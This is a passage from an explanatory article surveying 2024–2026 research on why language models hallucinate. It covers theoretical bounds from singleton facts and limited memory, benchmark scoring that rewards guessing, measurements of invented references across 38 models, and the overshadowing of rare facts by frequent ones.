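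Miao and Kearns treat the theory as a qualitative guide because the exact relationship between singletons, miscalibration and hallucination varied so much between models and datasets. Kalai and colleagues write that the experiments largely corroborate the theory. Kalai and Vempala were the two reviewers of Miao and Kearns's paper.

### How far the theorem reaches

Neither group claims that hallucination is inevitable, despite the title of the 2024 paper. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a summary for OpenAI, they add that a small model can find it easier to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to work out how confident it is. They claim that base models hallucinate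 because pre-training favours calibration, and that later training can reduce false statements by sacrificing some calibration.

Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once even in a corpus as large as the web, because developers go to great lengths to remove duplicates and because, in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. The minutes of public meetings, for example, are full of details that nobody repeats elsewhere. Such details are easy to overlook because most facts that come to mind are well known.

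Kalai and Vempala also note that their theorem does not explain one well-known kind of hallucination, the invented reference. Authors, universities and indexes all list publications, so an article's title should usually appear several times in a corpus. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models often invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

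The 2025 theorem also assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training text covers it. Real users may ask more about obscure people, or less. Kalai and colleagues admit that the assumption is unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it fails. So the 18% in the example is not a forecast of how often an assistant will get users' questions wrong. Kalai and Vempala concede that the messiness of real text could also reduce hallucination. For instance, models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts.

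The 2024 proof also assumes that all statements missing from the corpus are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this leaves almost no room for discovery. In science, existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. If each plausible idea has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes such ideas can expect one discovery for every falsehood.

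Researchers fine-tuned two open models on data from a materials database to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. They varied how many combinations of elements appeared only once in the training data. With more of these singletons, the models proposed more correct formulas for materials added to the database later. In a test on unseen materials from the same version of the database, more singletons led OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to produce both more discoveries and more hallucinations. When the researchers trained it on the same examples three or five times, its calibration got worse as singletons increased, and the number of discoveries no longer rose.

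Each of these singletons was a combination of elements that can form several materials, so the experiment tests the theorem only loosely. It does suggest that suppressing every guess would have a downside in fields where known facts make some guesses better than others. Known facts don't help a model guess a birthday, so the original assumption is reasonable for birthdays.

### Why guessing survives post-training

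Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model maximises its expected score by always guessing. Letting a model search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises its expected score when the search finds nothing.

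Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. That model may follow its instructions and still score "I don't know" lower than an otherwise fair answer with factual errors.

To show how this could affect developers' choices, the researchers tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and abstains if they don't. In February 2026, they ran this check on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced wrong answers from all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who selects methods by accuracy would therefore reject this method.

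They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the scoring rule in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses $L$. A model that is right with probability $q$ can expect $q - (1-q)L$ points from answering, which is above zero only if $q$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. Exams have long used penalties like this, but most earlier work on language models did not tell the model about them. A model that knows the rule can take the size of the penalty into account when deciding whether to guess.

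The table gives average scores without and with the check. The second and third columns of scores come from questions that stated the rule.

| Model | No rule stated, errors cost nothing | Rule stated, errors cost nothing | Rule stated, errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
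| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score. This was partly by design, because when errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With a point subtracted for each error, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 even when the question did not mention the penalty. So a penalty can reward caution without being stated, but stating it lets the same model do well under different rules.

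GPT-5-mini, which had scored slightly below o4-mini on accuracy, illustrates this second benefit. With a note in the question that errors carried no penalty, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so its earlier, lower score had come from caution rather than from knowing less.

But stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four models in the main experiment scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

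The experiment shows that a method that reduces hallucination can score worse on accuracy. It involved no model training, so it does not show how much of the hallucination in today's assistants is due to accuracy scoring. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Even a model that follows stated rules perfectly would have to estimate how much an error matters if someone asked for a birthday without giving a confidence threshold.

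## Why limited memory makes false claims look true

Kalai and colleagues derive their lower bound from facts missing from the corpus. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, instead consider a model that is trained on every true fact and can answer "I don't know". Any claim not in the training data counts as false, so the model only has to recognise what it was trained on to avoid errors. Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory will still accept some false claims, and that accepting them is the best use of its memory.

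### A compact set that accepts strangers

Programmers have long faced a similar problem. For example, a web browser may need to check addresses against a list of malicious sites that is too long to store. In 1970, Burton Bloom proposed a compact substitute, now called a Bloom filter. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, the program applies several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn any text into a random-looking position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an address, it looks up that address's positions. If any of them holds a 0, the address is certainly not on the list. If they all hold a 1, it probably is, but other addresses may have set those bits. The filter therefore never rejects an address on the list, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't. With about 9.6 bits per listed address, it accepts 1% of unlisted addresses,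 however long the addresses are.

In Guo and Li's comparison, the members are true claims, such as a statement of Marta Kovalenko's real birthday, and the strangers are all the plausible false claims.

A short argument shows how little memory such a filter can use. Imagine a public list of random rules, each of which accepts one claim in eight. A given rule accepts all of $n$ true facts with probability $1/8^n$, so it takes about $8^n$ attempts to find one that does. The filter only has to store that rule's number on the list, which takes $\log_2 8^n = 3n$ bits, or 3 bits per fact. False claims played no part in the choice, so the rule still accepts one in eight of them. With $b$ bits per fact, the share of false claims that the filter accepts is

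$$q = 2^{-b}$$

When true claims are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones, no filter that accepts every true claim can use less memory than this at the same false positive rate. A standard Bloom filter needs about 44% more.

Each person has 364 wrong birthdays. With 3 bits per person, the filter accepts the right date and about 45 wrong ones. Reducing the wrong ones to about one takes 8.5 bits per person ($\log_2 364$). Each extra bit halves the number of wrong dates accepted, so going from two to one takes as much memory as going from 364 to 182.

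### One score for facts and some falsehoods

A Bloom filter can only accept or reject a claim, whereas a model can assign degrees of confidence. Guo and Li prove that giving middling scores to the claims it can't classify with certainty is still not the model's best strategy. In their setup, the model gives each claim a score $x$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is $-\ln x$ if the claim is true and $-\ln(1-x)$ if it is false, a version of the cross-entropy loss used in pre-training. Its memory is the number of bits of information its weights contain about which claims are true.

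The theorem covers large sets of facts that make up a tiny share of all plausible claims. It says that the least memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of scores:

$$b = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of true claims that get the score $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the share of false claims that get it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

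For any given amount of memory, loss is lowest when all true claims and a share $q$ of the false claims get the same high score and every other false claim gets 0. Putting this into the formula gives $b = \log_2(1/q)$, the same bound as for the filter.

Middling scores don't help because the model needs memory to tell a false claim from the facts. If it can tell them apart, it can avoid any loss by giving the false claim a 0. Otherwise, the false claim gets the same score as the facts.

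The shared score depends on how often false claims come up. If the model has 3 bits per fact and meets equally many true and false claims, eight of every nine claims it accepts are true, so the score with the lowest loss is 8/9, or about 0.89. But if it has to score all 365 dates for each person, only one of the 46 or so dates it accepts is right, and the best score is about 0.02. The theorem therefore implies that some false dates will get the same score as the true one, but not that the model must be overconfident.

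### Why a stricter threshold does not help

With the optimal scores, having the model state only claims that score above some threshold doesn't help. A threshold below the shared score lets through all the facts and the share $q$ of false claims, and a threshold above it blocks everything.

Real networks produce more varied scores, so a stricter threshold can block some false claims, but it also blocks some true ones. Guo and Li point out that any rule for accepting or rejecting claims is itself a filter, however the model arrived at its scores. It therefore has to obey the bound for filters that may forget members as well as accept strangers. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, a paper that shares an author with the first, give a convenient form of this bound. If a model accepts a share $\alpha$ of the true facts, it must accept at least a share $\beta$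 of the false claims, where

$$\beta = 2^{-(b + h(\alpha))/\alpha}, \qquad h(\alpha) = -\alpha \log_2 \alpha - (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha)$$

With 3 bits per fact, this gives:

| True facts accepted | False claims accepted, at least | Wrong birthdays accepted per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 45.5 |
| 90% | 6.9% | 25 |
| 75% | 3.0% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1.4 |

A model that accepts only half of the true birthdays would still accept more than one wrong date per person. Guo and Li also show that a "reverse Bloom filter", which may reject some members of a set but never accepts a non-member, is impossible with a fixed number of bits per fact. To avoid accepting any false claim, the model would have to distinguish the facts it accepts from every plausible falsehood, and the memory this takes grows without limit as the number of plausible falsehoods grows.

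### How close trained networks come to the bound

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. About $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ such strings are possible, so storing the set exactly would take about 58 bits per string. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters and could store far less than that. At each training step, a network saw all 15,145 strings and an equal number of new random ones, and learned to tell the two groups apart.

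After 30,000 steps, some false strings still scored as high as the true ones. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the smallest divergence that could give the same losses. By the same measure, the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, close to the figure for the biography models.

Guo and Li also varied the weight given to losses on true strings. With a higher weight, the networks recognised true strings more reliably but accepted many more false ones, and they stored less information about each string. Guo and Li therefore suggest that training should put more emphasis on rejecting false claims. With a low weight, the scores spread out instead of gathering at two points, so the theory predicted the amount of memory better than the exact distribution of the scores.

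A second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pre-trained model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze its weights and trained a small set of new ones. This method is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and its rank determines how many weights are added. The model had to recognise 10,000 thirteen-digit numbers, which were either random identifiers or the ISBNs of real books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and correct check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their form.

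In twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pre-training helped the model learn faster, but the model came no closer to the minimum with real ISBNs than with random numbers. It stored only 0.17 bits per added weight at rank 4 and 0.27 at rank 2, so the number of trainable weights is a poor guide to how much memory a particular set of facts will get.

Both experiments trained models to judge claims labelled as true or false. A pre-training corpus rarely contains such labels, and a chatbot usually has to produce an answer rather than judge one. The results are good evidence that ordinary training can come close to the bound, but they do not show how often a chatbot will state something false.

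### Rules need memory too

A model also has to learn rules, and these take up some of the same memory. Xu and colleagues call arbitrary facts atomic, and call facts that follow from them by a rule composite. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, it follows that Carol is Alice's grandmother. They split the information that a model's weights $W$ contain about its training data $S$ into three parts:

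$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;A \mid \Theta) + I(W;T \mid Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The first term is the information the weights contain about the rules $\Theta$, and the second is the information they contain about the atomic facts $A$ once the rules are given. The last term is a record of which of all the true facts $Z$ happened to be in the training set $T$, which does not help the model tell true claims from false ones.

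Suppose a model has 4,000 bits for 1,000 atomic facts and accepts all of them as true. If it uses all its memory for these facts, each gets 4 bits, and the model must accept at least one in 16 false claims. If rules take 1,000 bits, each fact gets 3 bits and the minimum rises to one in eight. If a record of the training set takes another 1,000 bits, the minimum rises to one in four. But rules also save memory, since the model can work out composite facts without storing them. Learning a rule can therefore make a model more accurate overall while making it worse at rejecting false claims about arbitrary facts.

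Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in transformers with between 0.66 million and 18.4 million parameters. They trained the models on 24,704 atomic facts and a fixed number of composite facts, but varied the number of rules that connected them. They counted a false atomic claim as accepted if it scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact. Models trained with 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size trained with 16 or 256 rules, though the problem was smaller in larger models.

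This agrees with the theory, but the measure allows another explanation. The lowest-scoring true fact may be a composite one. A model that has learned one rule badly would then have a lower threshold and make more errors, even if it remembered the atomic facts just as well. Xu and colleagues call their evidence qualitative, and they did not measure the three kinds of information separately.

Models also learn a rule only if it is useful enough to justify the memory it takes. Gu and colleagues found that models learn biographies only above a certain share of the training data, and they saw the same pattern with a rule for calculating the slope between two points. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of this calculation, and mixed the collection with other web text. Models learned the calculation abruptly once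 they were large enough or the mathematical text made up a large enough share of the training data.

### Facts stored too coarsely

A model that has to give an answer can also go wrong on facts it has seen. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study a model that faces $N$ questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers. It has seen the answers to $M$ of them, a share $s = M/N$, and has $B$ bits of memory. They prove that its error rate is at least

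$$s\,\delta(B/M) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The second term covers facts that the model has never seen, where it can only guess. The first covers facts that it has seen but stored too coarsely. Here $\delta(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate with $r$ bits per fact. According to a classic result in information theory, an error rate of $D$ requires

$$r = \log_2 K - h(D) - D \log_2 (K-1)$$

bits per fact, with the same function $h$ as before. Tolerating some errors saves memory because one stored list of answers can stand in for every true list that is nearly the same.

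With ten possible answers, perfect storage takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits per fact. With half that many bits, even the best code gets about 26% of the seen facts wrong, compared with 45% for storing half of the answers exactly and guessing the rest. But the best code spreads its errors over all the facts, and nothing marks which answers are wrong. A model could instead store half of the answers exactly and say "I don't know" to the other questions. It would make no errors, but it would answer only 50% of the questions correctly instead of 74%.

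This seems to contradict Guo and Li's result that no amount of forgetting rules out errors. The results differ because Wang and colleagues don't count the memory needed to record which questions the model has seen. That record can take more memory than the answers themselves. In one of their examples, the model has seen 50 of 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. Storing the 50 answers takes 166 bits, but a list of which 50 questions it has seen would take about 400. A shorter, approximate list, like a Bloom filter, would include some questions that the model has never seen.

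The formula also shows that training on more facts doesn't necessarily make an ideal learner worse overall. With 5,000 questions and 160 bits of memory, increasing the number of seen facts from 50 to 500 raises the minimum error rate on those facts from 1.1% to 65.3%. But the minimum error rate across all 5,000 questions falls slightly, from 89.1% to 87.5%, because even a coarse memory of a fact is better than a blind guess.

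Wang and colleagues then taught language models invented facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They varied the amount of trainable memory by changing the LoRA rank. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the wrong digit for a name it had seen in training. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
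| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on names from outside the training data, and its error rate stayed near 90% however many facts they had taught it. Rewording the questions also made the model worse at recalling the taught facts. After it learned 8,192 facts at rank 16, its error rate rose from 33.4% on direct questions to 57.1% on reworded ones.

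It is less certain that the models ran out of room. At rank 4, LoRA adds about 3 million weights to Qwen3-8B, while 28,672 random digits contain only about 95,000 bits. Even at the 0.17 bits per weight that Guo and Li measured, the digits should fit several times over. Each fact also appeared only 20 times in training, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to store 2 bits per weight. Short training may therefore explain much of the error. Wang and colleagues use rank only as a rough stand-in for memory, and acknowledge that the training method also affects how much a model can store.

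### How real knowledge differs

The bounds in all three papers concern arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from anything else it knows. Real knowledge has more structure, so it takes less memory to store. Wang and colleagues tested a case in which each stored fact answered ten different questions. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when every question had its own unrelated answer.

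Birthdays have some structure too, since each person has exactly one, but the filter does not use this. With 8.5 bits per person, it still accepts about one wrong date for each person, although that is enough memory to write down the right date and reject all the others. The difference is even larger with less memory. At 3 bits per person, choosing at random among the dates that the filter accepts gives the right one about 2% of the time. A code designed to name one date per person could be right for about 47% of people with the same memory, according to Wang and colleagues' formula, if it needs no memory for their names.

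The assumption that true claims are rare fits names, dates and references well, because each has many plausible alternatives, but it does not fit yes-or-no questions, which can be answered with a single bit. When Guo and Li reduced the number of possible strings until 3% were true, their networks were still only 12% to 17% above the theoretical minimum, but the gap grew to 40% to 45% when 30% were true.

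The simple formula also gives every fact the same amount of memory. In real training, common facts get more, as Gu and colleagues found, so a model may make no mistakes about a famous person's birthday while storing almost nothing about an obscure person's. With zero bits, $q$ is 1, and the model cannot tell the right date from any of the wrong ones. Further training on a set of facts can also increase the memory they get, and a database outside the model removes the limit for the facts it contains.

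Guo and Li add that many standard training methods discourage memorisation, which leaves even less memory for rare facts. They cite an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time for people who appeared four times in its training data. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of these people wrong, and produced fluent profiles with invented details.

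## Scholarly references asked of 38 models

Language models are known for inventing references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that nearly 300 papers published at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 each contained at least one invented reference. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may invent references because of limited capacity rather than gaps in the corpus. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by measuring how the recall of references depends on a model's size and on how much people have written about the topic.

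### Collecting and checking the references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten different references on each of 24 topics. The topics were in six groups of four, and those in each group varied in breadth. One group was education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. The prompt asked for a standard format and ruled out commentary, which left little room for "I don't know". The only refusal was from GPT-5 Nano, on biometric voter registration. The models produced 8,913 references in total.

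SourceVerify, an automated service, searched scholarly databases for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with what it found. Each matching field raised the reference's score, each contradicted field lowered it, and each field the service could not confirm counted as zero. The researchers then multiplied the result by a relevance rating from another language model, so an accurate reference on the right topic scored 1.

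Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the service's reported accuracy excludes Smith's ratings. Human reviewers checked 288 references and agreed with the service on 94.4% of their ratings. The service never accepted a reference that the reviewers considered fake. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained at least one mistake.

### Recall, model size and topic

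Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers could not count how often a model had read about a topic. They used the number of works in OpenAlex, a public index of research, that mention the topic in their title or abstract. This ranges from 8.6 million for energy to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas. They then fitted a formula to the average scores of 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

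$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Multiplying a model's parameters by ten adds 1.48 to the sum in the brackets, while multiplying the number of works on a topic by ten adds only 0.46. By this formula, a model with ten times the parameters can do equally well on a topic with about 1/1,650 as many works.

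The 16 models are all dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not among them, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. It therefore gives a demanding test of the formula:

| | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| Works in OpenAlex | 1,222,665 | 32 |
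| Size: 1.48 × log₁₀ 1,600 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Topic: 0.46 × log₁₀ S | 2.80 | 0.69 |
| Constant | −5.19 | −5.19 |
| Sum | 2.35 | 0.24 |
| Predicted score | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Measured score | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The prediction is very close for the common topic and too high for the rare one. Some of the difference may be chance, because each measured score comes from at most ten references. But Smith and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models generally did worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. They estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, though the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Finding those 32 works in a database would take far less computation.

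The formula explains 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic adds another 18%. The formula fit better within single model families, where it explained 74% to 94% of the variation, but each family had only three to six models. Training also matters. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 on average and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.45, although the formula predicts the same score for both. Reasoning before answering, which can improve recall, raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered the scores of the 14B and 32B versions.

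Topic size is also an imperfect measure of how often a model has seen a fact. A topic with 32 works offers few relevant references to choose from, and the number of works is a poor guide to how often other texts cite each one. The effect of topic size remained when the researchers ignored relevance and checked only whether a reference's title exactly matched that of a real paper. But they did not control what the models were trained on, so the study cannot prove that more text on a topic causes better recall.

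Smith and colleagues chose this formula because they expected facts to interfere with one another, as in the linear memory, with a stronger signal for frequent facts and less noise in larger networks. The data fit this account but, as the researchers acknowledge, do not rule out others.

### From stock names to nearly correct references

The smallest models mostly produced formulaic references. Llama 3.2 1B gave 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

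SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. The rest were partly correct, for example a real article with the wrong journal. Among references that were not fully verified, the larger models had a higher share of these partly correct ones. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which examined references on computer science topics, reports that author names were the least accurate part in every model tested.

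Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Models of the same generation were probably trained on many of the same papers, so the difference supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity causes some invented references. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found a similar pattern within GPT-4.1, which reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word once they had more than about 1,000 citations.

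How often a model invents references depends on its size and on how readily it offers references at all. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5 Mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest rates, but they also gave far fewer references than the other eight models for the same prompts.

### What has changed since 2023

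Kandpal, Deng and colleagues had already shown in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) that the more training documents mention the subject of a question, the more accurately a model answers it. They counted documents in the training data, which is more direct evidence than a count of works in OpenAlex. They also found that accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within the BLOOM family of open models.

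Since then, models have learned many more obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

However, models of a given size have not become noticeably better at storing facts. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy on obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, the number of parameters a model needs to do equally well halves every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed that trend, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. So the gains in factual knowledge since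 2023 seem to come mostly from larger models.

If knowledge of obscure facts depends so strongly on size, researchers can also use it to estimate the size of models whose developers keep that size secret. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Some ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

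Li estimates the size of a closed model by finding the parameter count that matches its score on this line. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with a range from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. These figures are even less certain than the ranges suggest, because only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters.

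Li sorted the questions with the help of six models of increasing ability and dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This favours questions on which size helps, so part of the close fit comes from how Li selected the questions. Li also scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, 20.7 points below GPT-5.5, which gives an estimated size of 236 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-5.5. The estimate for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was about 1.3 trillion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model, and treats the estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds.

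### Are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

A model that fails to recall a fact may still produce something it has read often. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for this in answers to more than 26,000 questions about who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured how popular a person or place was by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer.

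When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) gave a wrong answer, that answer was more popular than the right one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the set of questions. In 20% to 40% of cases, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For instance, the model might name a film's producer as its director. The two groups overlap. The ranges were wider for five open models, at 44% to 79% and 5% to 47%.

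The first range is less striking than it sounds, because about half of a model's wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones even if it picked them at random from similarly popular names. For films, ChatGPT's wrong answers were generally more obscure than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions compared with 21. The basketball questions provide much better evidence. The wrong cities had a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the right ones, and ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same few cities. It was also right only 35% of the time, compared with 94% for films. Ni and colleagues conclude that models rely more on popular answers in areas where they know little.

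A later experiment shows that a wrong answer's fame alone does not make models more likely to choose it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models from four developers a description that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist was meant. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. At its higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly in 8.2% of those cases and in 13.5% of the others. One possible reason is that a model's weights store more facts about a famous scientist, including the one that rules that person out.

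Many of the models' mistakes did not come from missing knowledge. When Hu and colleagues asked about the facts separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning got both right in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, its errors almost disappeared. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models follow strong links between a scientist and an award, institution or field, even when the description rules that scientist out. Their test supplied both names, though, so it is weaker evidence of which name a model would produce by itself.

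### A frequent fact in place of a rare one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific kind of competition, called overshadowing, in which a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its context. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un, because the country's name outweighed the word "singer". DeepSeek-V3 likewise attributed *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

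The researchers trained models on invented statements made of random tokens. Several statements shared most of their tokens and had the same answer, while a rarer one was nearly identical but had a different answer. In a version with ordinary language, the statements described five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul. If the model answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event, the frequent answer has overshadowed the rare one.

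Zhang and colleagues measured this with a relative hallucination rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of rare prompts that get the frequent answer}}{\text{share of frequent prompts that get the frequent answer}}$$

They found that $R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

$$R = a \log \frac{x}{x_c}$$

Here $x$ can be relative popularity, relative length or model size, and the constants $a$ and $x_c$ differ for each. Relative popularity is the number of frequent statements for each rare one, which the researchers varied from 2 to 100. Going from 4 to 20 raises $R$ by as much as going from 20 to 100, because both are fivefold increases. Relative length is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets the rare fact apart. By the researchers' count, "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens, and only "singer" sets it apart, so its relative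 length is 7. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones had higher rates.

The law also predicted the rates in models fine-tuned on facts in ordinary language, with an average error of 8%. But it can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit, while a model that answers all the frequent prompts correctly can't have a rate above 1.

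An overshadowed fact may still be stored. Zhang and colleagues had a model predict the answer twice, once with the full prompt and once without the word that set the rare fact apart, and favoured answers that the word made more likely. This raised a Llama 2 model's share of correct answers on their artificial facts from 20.8% to 46.8% without further training. The model had picked up something about the rare fact, but the frequent one had outweighed it, much as the Colosseum, after being stored twice, outweighed the Space Needle in the linear memory.

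### Can larger models both recall and overshadow more?

Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall more, while Zhang and colleagues found that they overshadow more. The two results can both be true because the studies count different things. Smith and colleagues measured how accurate the models' answers were. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model replaces a rare answer with one particular wrong answer, and $R$ ignores all its other mistakes. Suppose two models produce these results:

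| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent facts answered correctly | 75% | 100% |
| Rare facts answered correctly | 20% | 40% |
| Rare facts given the frequent answer | 30% | 50% |
| Rare facts given some other wrong answer | 50% | 10% |
| Relative hallucination rate $R$ | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In this invented example, the large model recalls twice as many rare facts but has a higher rate of overshadowing. It makes fewer random mistakes, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes come from a frequent fact.

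The effect of size also depends on when researchers measure it. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tracked overshadowing during training in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using similar random-token facts. The overshadowing rate often approached 100% early on and later fell to zero. Larger models began to overshadow sooner but also recovered faster, so a larger model can look worse than a smaller one early in training and better later.

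Huang and colleagues explain this by noting that most of the loss at first comes from frequent facts, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned those, rare facts make up more of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. Recovery took longer with larger datasets, which contained more distinct rare facts. They suggest that models trained on trillions of tokens may never fully recover, but the largest dataset they tested had only 26 million.

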